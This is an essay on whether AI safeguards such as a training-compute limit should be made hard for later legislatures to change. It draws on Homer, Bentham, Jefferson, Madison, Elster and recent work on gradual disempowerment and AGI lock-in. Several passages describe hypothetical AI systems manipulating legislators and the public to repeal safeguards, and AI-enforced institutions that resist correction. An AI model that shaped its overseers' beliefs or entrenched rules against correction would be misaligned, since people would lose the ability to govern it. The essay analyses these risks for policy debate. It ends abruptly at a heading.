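# Founders' Foresight Versus Successors' Knowledge in Judging AI Safeguards

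## Founders, successors and the two ways judgment can fail

An AI safeguard is a rule, an institution or a technical limit meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm or escaping human control. Examples include a law that requires a licence for training very large AI systems and a regulator with the power to inspect data centres. Some safeguards are harder to undo than others. The next legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by simple majority, but it would have much more difficulty undoing a treaty, a two-thirds requirement or a limit built into hardware.

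The founders of a safeguard are the people or institutions that set it and try to make it last. Its successors are those who later hold the power to keep, change or drop it. Binding means making the safeguard harder for successors to change than an ordinary decision. The argument for binding is that successors may decide badly because AI or its makers have distorted their judgment. Against this, founders must write their rule before they have seen the technology it governs. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report on legal tools for the period before advanced AI arrives, traces both arguments to the prospect of radical change, which gives people a reason to settle terms early but also makes it hard for them to know what they are settling.

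Founders and successors need not belong to different generations, as they did when Thomas Jefferson and Jeremy Bentham attacked laws by which the dead bind the living. With AI they may be five years apart, and the successors may be the same legislature after an election or two. Five years is still a long time for the technology. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the lowest rate, a system that takes a large data centre to train today would need less than one two-hundredth of that computation in five years.

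### The Ulysses contract

The usual model for binding comes from Homer's *Odyssey* (1900 translation). The goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their death. He stops his crew's ears with wax and has them lash him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When he begs, they tighten the ropes, and they untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

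A Ulysses contract is a commitment someone makes now to block a choice they expect to make later with impaired judgment. Ulysses's own contract is reasonable because he is clear-headed when he orders his crew to tie him to the mast, knows what the danger is, and can predict almost to the hour when his judgment will lapse. It also helps that the lapse is temporary and that everyone aboard can tell when it ends.

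Pelc (2026) begins *Ulysses Unbound* by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, a question he also puts to his students. In the poem they can tell because he starts begging to be released when the song starts. Without such a visible cause, the crew would have two contradictory orders from the same captain, and he would have heard more by the time he gave the second. The Sirens promise that whoever listens will leave wiser. Successors who want to loosen a safeguard will also say that they know more than the founders did, and they will often be right.

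Psychiatry has had to turn the story into a procedure. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe a man, P, who has been admitted to hospital about twenty times and who lost his car and everything in his flat during one manic episode. When well, he asks doctors to treat him by force at the start of the next episode, and he can list his warning signs, such as fast speech. Gergel and Owen would honour such a directive if the writer has the capacity to decide about treatment, chooses freely, and draws on clear experience of past episodes and the harm they did. The warning signs alone are not enough to justify forced treatment. If the patient refuses, clinicians must test whether he has lost the capacity to decide, and a patient who still has it may revoke the directive at any time.

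Dutch law, on their account, omits that test. One Dutch directive authorised six weeks of detention for a woman if she showed two of eight signs, which included unusual spending and inviting people to dinner, things many healthy people also do. According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, a study of British patients' views, the main concern about these directives is still how to confirm that a patient's judgment is impaired when a directive takes effect. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, reject them for these patients because both the loss of competence and the benefit of confinement are uncertain. They warn that a patient who has merely changed her mind could become a "prisoner of her previous self".

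An AI safeguard has weaker support than P's directive. Nobody can point to twenty earlier occasions when a public was manipulated into dropping an AI safeguard and regretted it, and nobody independent of politics has an accepted test of a legislature's judgment, as a clinician might for a patient. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends refusing a later request for revision when the environment has "predictably captured" the person making it, but for AI that prediction is disputed.

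Founders also bind other people. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a book on constitutions and self-binding, the political theorist Jon Elster (2000) writes that he no longer regards self-binding as the essence of constitution-making. He now thinks that people in politics mostly try to bind others, and he notes that Ulysses not only had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in his rowers' ears. Founders are not reliably calm, either. In an earlier essay, *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster (1995) found that new constitutions almost always follow a crisis, which tends to foster passion, and that future generations have no representatives when they are written. A safeguard that a government adopts in the weeks after an AI disaster would have the same defects.

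It is also unclear when safeguards should be lifted. *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, a forum post that argues for choosing limits "while we still can", imagines an ending in which Ulysses, once untied, orders the ship back to the Sirens' island. There is no obvious point at which AI's commercial and military attractions would stop tempting people.

### A limit on training computation

Suppose a legislature bans building any AI system that uses more than a set amount of training computation unless the public approves, through a vote in the legislature after open hearings. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train a system. Some governments already use it to decide which developers must report to them and test their systems. The founders in this example also require a two-thirds majority for any change to the rule.

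Proposals of this kind exist, and they differ mainly in how much discretion they leave successors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a little under the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill in the United States Congress, is looser. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, and the department's head could define "advanced" and move the threshold as the technology develops. That arrangement can adapt well to new knowledge, but it also means that anyone who wants a weaker rule has to influence only one office.

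The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, falls between these two. It calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Like "out of earshot" in Homer, these conditions mark when the restraint can end. They are less reliable, because an AI system or a company could manufacture public buy-in, while nobody aboard the ship could fake the Sirens' silence.

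### Manipulation, impatience and capture

Five years later, the legislature debates repeal. Founders who distrust the legislature may have any of three failings in mind, and "corruption" here means any of them.

Manipulation is changing people's beliefs or choices by means other than good reasons and true information. It would show in what the legislators believe. They might vote for repeal because they believe that a new system passed tests it never took, or that thousands of constituents wrote letters that a machine wrote. Barnett expects that AI companies may use their own systems to persuade the public. Persuasion is not manipulation when the arguments are sound and the facts are true, even if an AI system supplies them. A rough test is whether the legislators would keep their belief after learning how they formed it.

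Impatient legislators, by contrast, may have every fact right but give near-term benefits more weight than they would endorse on reflection. They agree that an eighteen-month safety review is worth having, then waive it for the current system because hospitals want it this winter. Their inconsistency reveals their impatience, since they would readily impose the same delay on a system due in three years. Growing dependence on AI adds to the pressure. As Barnett points out, once the economy, the armed forces and daily life rely on AI, people notice the drawbacks of restraint more than the risks of continuing, even if those risks are larger.

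Capture is control of a public decision by the people it should restrain. The evidence for it lies more in who drafts the bill, who pays for the campaigns and who employs the only engineers able to check a safety claim than in anyone's state of mind. An exemption that fits two companies' planned training runs would strongly suggest capture. Barnett notes that the leaders of AI companies believe in the benefits of building advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from it, so they can lobby hard in complete sincerity.

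A remedy for one of these failings may do nothing for another. The philosopher János Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, reports the legal theorist Jeremy Waldron's argument that a delaying procedure is enough to deal with passing panic or temptation. A delay would also help against impatience, but it would do little to stop a well-funded lobby, which can wait. A two-thirds requirement makes capture harder, but a campaign that has misled most of the public will still meet it.

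Waldron's main objection, as Kis sets it out, is that people disagree in good faith about politics, so when a later majority rejects an earlier one's view, this may reflect only a change in the distribution of opinion. There is no reason to treat the founders' opinion as the community's real one. Founders who treat every vote for repeal as a symptom of lost capacity are like someone who applies the Dutch list of eight signs without testing capacity.

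### What founders may not know

The founders of the computation limit may be wrong about what the technology can do. They picked a number because systems above it seemed dangerous and systems below it did not, but better methods could bring dangerous systems under the limit. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a system that took 10²⁴ operations in 2025 could be matched with 10²² a little more than four years later, or in little more than one year at the highest estimate that Barnett cites. To prevent this, the 2025 agreement would also restrict research into better methods. Developers have other ways round a limit. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing rules attach duties to the computation used in training but not to the computation a finished system uses when it runs, although running a system for longer can also raise its abilities. The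 founders may also err in the other direction, since systems above the limit may turn out to be harmless and useful.

Conditions can change even if the founders have judged the technology correctly. Barnett's own plan for restraint depends on a few factories making nearly all advanced AI chips and relatively few large data centres holding most of them. It also depends on the United States and China being able to get their allies to join. Chip smuggling, training across many small sites or a war between the two powers would each undo part of that. Homer gives an example later in the same book. Ulysses makes his crew swear not to touch the sun god's cattle, trusting that Circe's provisions will last. The wind then holds them on the island for a month, the food runs out, and the starving men decide they would rather drown than die of hunger. Ulysses had foreseen the temptation but not the month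 of wind. The prohibition was still sound, because Zeus sank the ship after the crew killed the cattle.

Finally, founders may understand the danger and the conditions and still not know which safeguards work. The 2025 agreement uses computation as an available proxy for what systems can do, which its drafters would have preferred to limit directly. Barnett writes that inspectors have no method for proving that a developer has deleted every copy of a dangerous model, and that devices that could tell training from ordinary use inside a data centre are at most prototypes.

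Errors of all these kinds lead to obsolescence, the loss of fit between a founders' rule and later technology, facts or conditions.

### The comparison

A flaw in successors justifies binding them only if the founders' rule would lead to better decisions than the successors would make. Kis makes this comparison when he asks which feasible procedure is more likely to allow correct decisions. He shows that one can prefer a restrictive procedure on those grounds without supposing that anyone has lost the ability to reason.

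Suppose, as an invented example, that successors in a corruptible legislature, if free to change the computation limit, would wrongly drop it in 30 cases out of 100. That is a poor record, but a binding limit would fail more often if it had become obsolete in 40 cases out of 100 and successors could not repair it.

The size of the errors matters as well as their number. Barnett classes the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, so one wrongful repeal could do more harm than many years of needless restriction. This favours binding successors only if the rule's flaw is that it has become too strict. A limit that has become too loose lets the dangerous model through, and a two-thirds requirement that also covers tightening would make that limit harder to correct.

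Binding carries its own risks. Lundahl and colleagues make this point against clinicians who confine a patient on the principle of "better safe than sorry." The principle assumes that confinement is safe, and for their patients it may not be. With AI, the means of binding may become much stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that advanced AI will let people make commitments that last indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that a technique for entrenching good principles in AI systems could also entrench badly chosen or malicious ones. The result would be lock-in, a situation that is very hard or impossible to reverse, and successors who saw the mistake might be unable to correct it.

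The debate over repealing the computation limit can go two ways. In one, three companies have built data centres that are profitable only if they may train larger systems. They finance the campaigns of the committee's members, their chatbots tell users that the limit is holding up a cancer cure, and the legislature repeals the limit without asking for any safety tests. In the other, five years of testing have shown that computation predicts danger poorly. Small systems trained with newer methods have caused the serious incidents, large ones for weather and medicine have caused none, and the legislature replaces the limit with a rule based on tested abilities. The statute book would record the same repeal in both cases. A real debate would probably mix the two, with the companies funding the campaigns and citing the test results, which are correct.

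## The older argument over laws that later generations cannot change

Long before anyone proposed a limit on computation, legislators argued about whether to trust the makers of a rule or the people who later want to repeal it. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham sided with those who wanted repeal in *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), which examines bad arguments that members of Parliament used to block reform. Two of these arguments concern founders. Some members rejected a bill because it departed from the wisdom of their ancestors. Others held that Parliament could not even consider it, because an earlier Parliament had declared the existing law unchangeable.

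### Bentham's case against irrevocable laws

Bentham first argues that the latest generation has the most experience, because it can add the records of everyone before it to what it has seen itself. People credit "old times" with the wisdom of old age, but the oldest have the most experience only among people alive at the same time. Bentham therefore calls what people admire in old times the "wisdom of the cradle". He grants that earlier ages produced people of genius, but even a genius can use only what the age knows. Under Henry VIII, he writes, England had no book from which a legislator could learn anything useful about penal law or political economy, and some members of the House of Lords may have been unable to read. More than a century later, Lord Chief Justice Hale, whom lawyers still revered in Bentham's day, admitted that he could not say what theft was, but he had no doubts about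 hanging people for witchcraft.

He then argues that a legislature can find out what the country needs now, but can make only a "rough and almost random guess" about what it will need in ten years. In *Fallacies Of Anti-Reformers* (1824), a review of the book, Sydney Smith shortened this to "blind guess". An irrevocable law thus lets legislators who can only guess at future needs decide for successors who could learn what those needs are.

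Bentham adds an argument about motive to the one about knowledge. Even if the founders were much cleverer than their successors and understood the successors' interests better than the successors did, they would still have to care about those interests as much as the successors do. He asks whether founders' love for a later generation could ever equal "that same generation's love for itself", and he expects nobody to say yes on reflection.

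He also distrusts the motives of people who invoke their ancestors. Nobody consults ancestors about how to sail a ship or cure a disease, and he thinks politicians consult them about law because many politicians profit from abuses that old laws protect. Supporters of a good law can point to what it does, so only a bad law needs the defence that nobody may change it. On this view, capture mostly keeps old rules in force. He thinks poorly of living legislators too, and describes the House of Commons of his day as a place where members begged or bought their seats and where ignorance disqualified nobody. He still wants that Parliament to be free to change any law, because a living tyrant may listen and relent, which a "dead tyrant" cannot do.

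Bentham recommended that legislatures provisionally keep existing laws rather than rewrite everything each year. He also recommended compensation for people who lose when a legislature breaks an earlier promise. Smith illustrated the rule with a ship's captain, who may leave the next captain as much advice as he likes but no commands.

The argument from experience depends on experience reaching successors undistorted. Bentham partly recognized this when he wrote that the world grows wiser as it grows older unless experience has become "barren". He thought two generations are equal in what they see for themselves, and the later one is ahead only in what it learns from the reports of others. Anyone who falsifies those reports, for example by hiding accidents or inventing witnesses, therefore undermines the successors' only advantage in knowledge. After ten years of doctored reports, a legislature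 could know less than it did at the start.

Even so, distorting the record of later experience does not make the founders' guess more accurate. Whether a rough guess or slanted evidence is better depends on the question. Unlike a guess, which can be wrong in any direction, slanted evidence is wrong in the direction that suits whoever slanted it. Founders may do better on matters that change slowly, such as how people behave when they can profit from cutting corners. Successors may still come closer on how dangerous a particular machine will be in ten years, even if some of their reports have been doctored.

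The argument from motive has a different gap. Successors decide for later generations as well as for themselves, so they are in the same position toward those generations as the founders were toward them. A generation that loves itself may still leave nothing to the next. The argument is therefore strong against founders who want to settle how their successors live, but weaker against founders who want to stop their successors from doing something that a third generation could not undo. Self-love also does little to prevent impatience, since people who love themselves still neglect their own later interests.

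### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson wanted all laws to expire. In his letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, he begins from the claim that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and take what it produces but may not use it up. If a man could leave unlimited debts on his land, he could consume in his lifetime what the land would yield for generations, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

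To work out how long a debt could bind people, Jefferson first imagined a generation who all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he turned to a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon. He calculated that a society with 23,994 births a year would have 348,417 people over 21 at any moment, and that half of them would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, most of the adults who could have agreed to a debt are gone, and he thought the same limit applied to every law and constitution. He called enforcing one for longer "an act of force and not of right".

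The mortality table shows whose consent a law can claim, but not who has better judgment. Judgment becomes relevant when Jefferson answers the objection that successors who can repeal a law are as free as if it had lapsed. He disagrees because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions take over the public councils, and bribery corrupts them. He concludes that a law of limited duration is easier to manage than one that needs a repeal.

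Jefferson treats the corruption of successors as an argument against lasting laws. Whether it is a good argument depends on whether the corrupting interests want to keep a law or end it. Jefferson had in mind hereditary offices and perpetual monopolies, whose holders can keep them just by blocking repeal. With an expiry date, they would have to win renewal instead. But if a law restrains a powerful industry, an expiry date helps the industry, which then only needs to block renewal. Jefferson's scheme would make such a safeguard easier to end than an ordinary statute, which stays in force until it is repealed.

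### Madison on stability and public passion

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790, that Jefferson's idea was a great one but did not fit "the course of human affairs". Some debts, he wrote, benefit the people who inherit them. A country may borrow to repel an invasion that would have harmed it for generations, and may need more than 19 years to repay the loan. Madison thought fairness required only that the dead leave the living no more burdens than benefits.

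If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them unless the legislature renewed them in time. People who wanted to restore the old distribution of property would fight people who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and the uncertainty would discourage steady work and give the shrewd an advantage. If constitutions lapsed, Madison feared a period without government and factions that would form only because a revision was due. He also feared that a government that changed so often would lose the "prejudices in its favor which antiquity inspires", which he considered useful even in the most enlightened age.

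These are good reasons to keep laws in force until somebody changes them, but they do not depend on the founders having been wise. A long-lived constitution would inspire what Madison called "prejudices" in its favor whether or not its founders had judged well. Property owners need to know which rules will hold next year, and mediocre rules can meet that need. These reasons also do not support irrevocable laws, since a law that the legislature can repeal by simple majority still gives people a settled rule in the meantime. Madison even wrote that he would like to see Jefferson's principle proclaimed in the United States, as a curb on unjust burdens that the living might impose on their successors.

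Madison had gone further two years earlier in *Federalist 49* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays supporting the proposed Constitution. He was answering a different plan of Jefferson's, which would have called a constitutional convention in Virginia whenever two of the three branches of government wanted one, each by a two-thirds vote. Madison agreed that a way to appeal to the people should stay open for "great and extraordinary occasions". But he argued that every appeal implies a defect in the government, and that frequent appeals would deprive it of the veneration that comes with age. He thought a nation of philosophers could respect the laws through reason alone, but he did not expect such a nation to exist.

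He also thought that later conventions would decide badly. The Americans had rewritten their constitutions successfully, he argued, because the danger they were in had held back the passions most hostile to order. They also trusted their leaders and shared a hatred of the old government, and party spirit had not yet influenced the changes. Later revisers would lack these advantages. His greatest objection was that legislators, who had friends and relations everywhere, would win seats in any convention and judge their own conduct. In such a convention "the passions, therefore, not the reason, of the public" would decide.

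This part of *Federalist 49* concerns the quality of judgment, and its warning about legislators who judge their own case is about capture. The passage is much less convincing as praise of the founders. Danger, enthusiasm for leaders and shared resentment can explain why people agreed, and Madison himself says that the enthusiasm "stifled the ordinary diversity of opinions". A group in that condition can easily agree on a mistake and have nobody to point it out.

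### Founders in a crisis

The case for binding later generations depends on founders being clearer-headed than their successors. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster used Homer's story to describe self-binding in general, and many writers have since seen constitutions as a people's protection against its own unwise decisions. Elster finds an early version of this idea in Spinoza, who pointed out that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but gave them no power to repeal an established law. Elster credits a remark by his friend the historian Jens Arup Seip with much of his later doubt about this view.

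In later work, *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, Elster (2015) also questions whether founders are clearer-headed than their successors. He returns to his finding that constitutions usually follow a crisis, and argues that the fear, anger and enthusiasm of such times distort what people believe. Yet without these passions, founders could not overcome the interests that block reform. All five French republics began in war, revolution or the threat of a coup. Canada tried to remake its constitution in 1990 and 1992 without a crisis, and failed both times. Sweden, which reformed its constitution calmly between 1969 and 1974, is the clearest exception.

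On 28 July 1789 the French National Assembly adopted a rule that was close to a Ulysses contract, requiring it to discuss any constitutional or legislative proposal on three different days. The rule failed on 4 August, when the Assembly, frightened by attacks on castles and then swept up in enthusiasm, virtually abolished feudalism overnight. When a member complained that the rule had been broken, others answered that patriotism did not need three days, and that waiting was pointless because such feelings could not change. Elster calls this a hot-cold empathy gap, in which people gripped by an emotion fail to foresee that it will fade.

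Founders may also want to bind their successors out of pride, since those who admire their own constitution will want to protect it from people they consider lesser. Elster quotes Bentham's mockery of the French framers of 1791: twelve hundred deputies quarrelled for two and a half years and none of them liked the whole result, yet they expected 25 million people to be satisfied with it for ever. A strict amendment rule may therefore be a symptom of overconfidence. Elster concludes that impartial founders, who give no special weight to the values of their own generation, would make amendment relatively easy.

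The German constitution of 1919 shows how haste can lead framers to miss a flaw. One article allowed the president to take emergency measures but required him to suspend them if parliament asked. Another allowed him to dissolve parliament, so he could threaten to do so whenever it tried to use that check. Elster believes that framers working without street violence and foreign pressure might have noticed how the two articles worked together. He writes that this flaw gave Hitler a way to power.

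Elster claims only that passionate founders have a weak tendency to write bad rules. Norway's framers of 1814 ignored the obvious fact that the great powers would not let the country become independent. They still wrote what he considers the most liberal constitution of its time, although it barred Jews and Jesuits. Nearly all of it survived the union with Sweden that followed. Some founders have also acted against their own interests. In 1919 the German Social Democrats gave women the vote even though they expected this to lose them elections.

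Elster's cases come from Western countries and illustrate how passion works, but they do not show whether founders err more often than the ordinary legislatures that succeed them. People can also learn from a crisis. Bentham thought that the severest disasters gave later generations "the most useful warning", and founders who write just after a disaster remember the warning, while their successors may have forgotten it. But a disaster shows more clearly that something is wrong than what to change. After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, an angry public demanded a new constitution, although Elster doubts that the old one was among the main causes of the crash. In his earlier essay, Elster suggested that founders could guard against such errors by delaying when their rules take effect, but he added that a country in crisis can rarely wait.

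### Disagreement and weakness of will

Even calm founders face another objection. In Homer's story, Ulysses expects to lose his reason. Verbeek (2007) distinguishes this from a version in which he keeps his reason but foresees that his preferences will change. On the standard theory of rational choice, this second Ulysses would be right to steer for the Sirens once his preferences change, because he will then want that most. Verbeek reports that Elster advises treating the coming change as if it were weakness of will, the failure to do what one judges best, and binding oneself in advance.

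That may be sound advice for a single person, but it is much harder to justify for a legislature, whose preferences can change without any member becoming weak-willed. Suppose 60 of 100 members vote for a safeguard, and five years later 55 vote to repeal it. If 15 seats have passed from supporters to opponents, every member may have voted from settled conviction both times.

This is the centre of Waldron's objection to constitutional self-binding in *Precommitment and disagreement* (1998). He was criticising the legal scholar Stephen Holmes, who had asked in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) how a constitution ratified two centuries ago could still have such power over people's lives. Part of Holmes's answer, according to Kis, was that a group cannot decide anything while its way of deciding is constantly in dispute, so founders who fix a procedure enable later generations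 to act. Waldron replied that a voting procedure leaves the result open, whereas Ulysses ruled out one particular act because he expected to be out of his mind when he chose it.

Founders cannot escape the objection by entrenching only what nobody disputes. *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber, 2012) describes Waldron's position that people also disagree about individual rights and the structure of government, and that there is no algorithm for settling who is right. But if the founders cannot prove that they were right, a later majority cannot prove that it is right either, so it can claim the authority to decide but not better knowledge.

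Waldron's other objection is that the people who enforce the binding have to use their own judgment. Ulysses's crew carried out an exact order, but judges who apply an abstract constitutional principle have to interpret it. Part of the decision then passes from the founders to officials who live among the successors and may have been captured by the same interests. Kis answers that this objection would also count against elected legislatures, whose members are a tiny fraction of the citizens and take no binding instructions from them. If Waldron accepts representative government, he cannot reject every arrangement in which some people judge on behalf of others.

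Waldron thinks it presumptuous of founders to expect later majorities to crush minorities' rights, and proposes assuming instead that citizens deliberate about justice and the common good. Kis accepts this assumption for the sake of argument, provided it covers officials too. Their dispute therefore does not address corruption. Waldron shows that a vote for repeal is not evidence of bad judgment, but founders could have other evidence, such as payments to legislators or falsified safety tests.

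His objection is strongest when the founders were divided. A small majority adopted the Spanish constitution of 1931 and, as Elster describes it, imposed its secular principles on everyone else. It would be strange to treat that majority's decision as the nation's sober judgment and a later majority's as a temptation to be resisted. The framers of Spain's 1978 constitution sought consensus by holding committee sessions in secret and barring any party from presenting a complete draft. Agreement among opponents is harder to attribute to one party's interest or prejudice, so successors have more reason to respect it. But much of the agreement in 1978 came from trading votes on the Church, regional autonomy and economic policy, so a delegate could support a clause without believing it was right.

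## Why AI is said to make successors less trustworthy, and the objections

Jefferson feared that bribery and faction would corrupt later legislators, and Madison feared passion. AI adds the possibility that the technology a safeguard restrains will help form the opinions of the people who decide whether to keep it. An aircraft maker may lobby for weaker safety rules, but its aircraft do not advise legislators on how to vote. The argument for binding successors on this ground has four premises:

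1. AI will shape what successors believe and what they want.
2. Successors will not notice this, or will notice too late.
3. The mistakes they make as a result may be permanent.
4. Founders can see this coming while their own judgment is still sound.

If all four hold, founders have a reason to refuse in advance some changes that successors will ask for. The computer scientist Edward Chang reaches this conclusion in *Architectural Wisdom*, which proposes a layer of control above an AI system to decide whether the system may pursue a given objective, and under what constraints. One component lets people revise the layer's rules, but Chang would protect some rules from revision by any later person or institution whose capture was predictable. He argues that refusing such a reviser "protects agency rather than violates it".

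Chang's main support is the story of Ulysses, in which nobody doubts that the Sirens' song will work. He uses it as an illustration and reports no experiments. For AI, somebody has to show that successors would predictably be captured and explain how it would happen, step by step.

### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions have needed people to function. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections do, and that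 people overlook it because it has never been absent.

AI that replaces workers, soldiers and officials would weaken the state's dependence on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can neglect their citizens because they hardly tax them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would be in a similar position.

A safeguard could lose its defenders in the same way. Companies replace staff with AI because their competitors do, and spend some of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Citizens follow the debate through AI systems that choose and summarise their news. The legislature still decides whether to repeal the safeguard, but much of what its members know about it has reached them through AI systems made by the companies it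 restrains. Nobody has to plan this, since each participant only follows ordinary incentives. People may not notice it either, because they could grow richer every year while their share of influence fell.

Kulveit and colleagues add that using one institution to correct another can backfire. For example, if automation leaves people without wages and the state supports them, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

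Their case for permanence is that even tyrants have needed people who could refuse orders or rebel, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed, but automated police and armies would remove that check. This would happen late in the process, however, and a legislature voting on the computation limit in five years would probably not have reached that stage. A mistaken repeal could still be permanent for a different reason, such as the spread of a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

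### Policy myopia

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. Policy myopia is the tendency to address visible crises and neglect slower but larger dangers. Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for attention to make it worse by promoting whatever is most dramatic. Agencies would then move money and staff from prevention to emergencies, and their specialists in long-term risks would leave. Officials would also hand more decisions to AI because it is faster, which would leave them less able to challenge its recommendations. This is mainly an account of impatience, since officials may know that prevention matters more and still not fund it.

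Sahoo models the loss of skill with an equation for human capacity *C*, an institution's ability to contest and change what AI systems recommend:

*C*(next year) = *C*(this year) × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*)

*D* is the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI, from 0 to 1. *U* is 1 if its staff do not use their own judgment that year and 0 if they do. An institution that delegates everything and whose staff never use their own judgment keeps 83 per cent of its capacity each year, so about 39 per cent remains after five years and 16 per cent after ten. In Sahoo's simulations, it takes 15 to 20 years for capacity to fall too low for a practical recovery. This takes 40 to 50 years at slower rates of loss and 8 to 12 at faster ones. Giving people a formal right to challenge AI decisions delays the point from about 18 years to about 25.

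The equation has no term that lets capacity grow, although a real institution could hire and train people, or respond to public alarm. Decline is therefore built into the equation, and the simulations mostly show how quickly capacity would fall at different rates. Sahoo took the rates from research on outsourcing, unused skills and people working with AI. None of those studies covered a government that had delegated its decisions to AI, because no such government exists.

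He also tests the idea against the United States federal budget. By his classification, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and did not recover after the financial crisis. He puts the 2007 figure at about 86 per cent of all federal spending, which is impossible because the government spent more than $2 trillion that year. Even if the dollar figures are right, nearly all of them predate officials' access to capable AI systems, which suggests that legislatures neglect prevention even without AI.

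Part of Sahoo's account also counts against binding successors. He expects AI systems to keep applying the values people gave them in 2026 after people's values have changed, and he expects institutions to have lost the skill to correct the systems by then. In that case the founders' choices cause the harm, and successors need more power to change those choices.

### Resistance along the way

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. In these accounts, people hardly react to losing work and influence, but in the past they have organised. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI, and other opponents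 have gone on hunger strike or tried to spoil training data. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals AI displaces may organise better than earlier workers could. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths, which makes a single worldwide loss of influence less likely.

He adds that expectations about AI can change what happens. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A prediction of disempowerment may then prompt people to prevent it. This weakens founders' claims to foresee their successors' passivity, because the successors will have heard the prediction too.

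Jedlička does not claim that resistance will succeed. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often brief, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before anything interrupted it. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they have often done so before. He expects workers and firms that depend on AI to side with the companies and form a bloc of "AI-loyalists".

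People who resist can also judge badly. An angry movement might insist on keeping the computation limit after tests had shown it to be useless. But if people do organise, they have time to reverse a slow loss of influence, so founders have less reason to bind them against it. A dangerous model could be released in a single afternoon, and they would have much less chance of undoing that. Jedlička's critique therefore leaves the case for binding strongest where one decision could do irreversible harm before opposition had formed.

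### The same tools for good and bad rules

Founders can make permanent mistakes too. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would allow people to build institutions that pursue fixed aims for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given person.

Written constitutions leave gaps, and each generation of officials fills them differently. An AI system could instead store the founders' aims in great detail and work out what they imply in new cases. Its operators could keep copies in many places and use error-correcting codes to keep the stored aims from decaying. Before an important decision, they could start a fresh copy, whose aims would have had no chance to change. If AI systems also ran the army and the police, no human officers could join a revolt. Finnveden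 and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers would have agreed to it.

Their examples of aims that such an institution could preserve include democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, reverence for a particular religion, and obedience to whatever one group of people would have wanted. The same techniques would work for any of these aims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives similar examples. AI "treaty bots" could enforce an agreement between two countries even after both had come to regret it, and surveillance that exposes people plotting a coup could also identify dissenters.

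Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution would resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Voters could then lift a limit on computation, but no company or agency could. However, those who argue for binding successors distrust the voters too, because they think AI will shape what voters believe and want. Letting voters lift the limit exposes it to manipulation, while forbidding them to do so removes the ordinary way to correct the founders' errors. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could, at the extreme, protect its values by preventing any reasoning that might change them, which would end progress in philosophy.

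They also argue that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. This is a good reason to forbid irreversible acts, as long as people can still lift the prohibition. A two-thirds requirement meets that condition because a large enough majority can remove it, but a treaty bot fails it if the bot keeps enforcing the treaty when everyone bound by it regrets it.

### When every wish to repeal counts as proof

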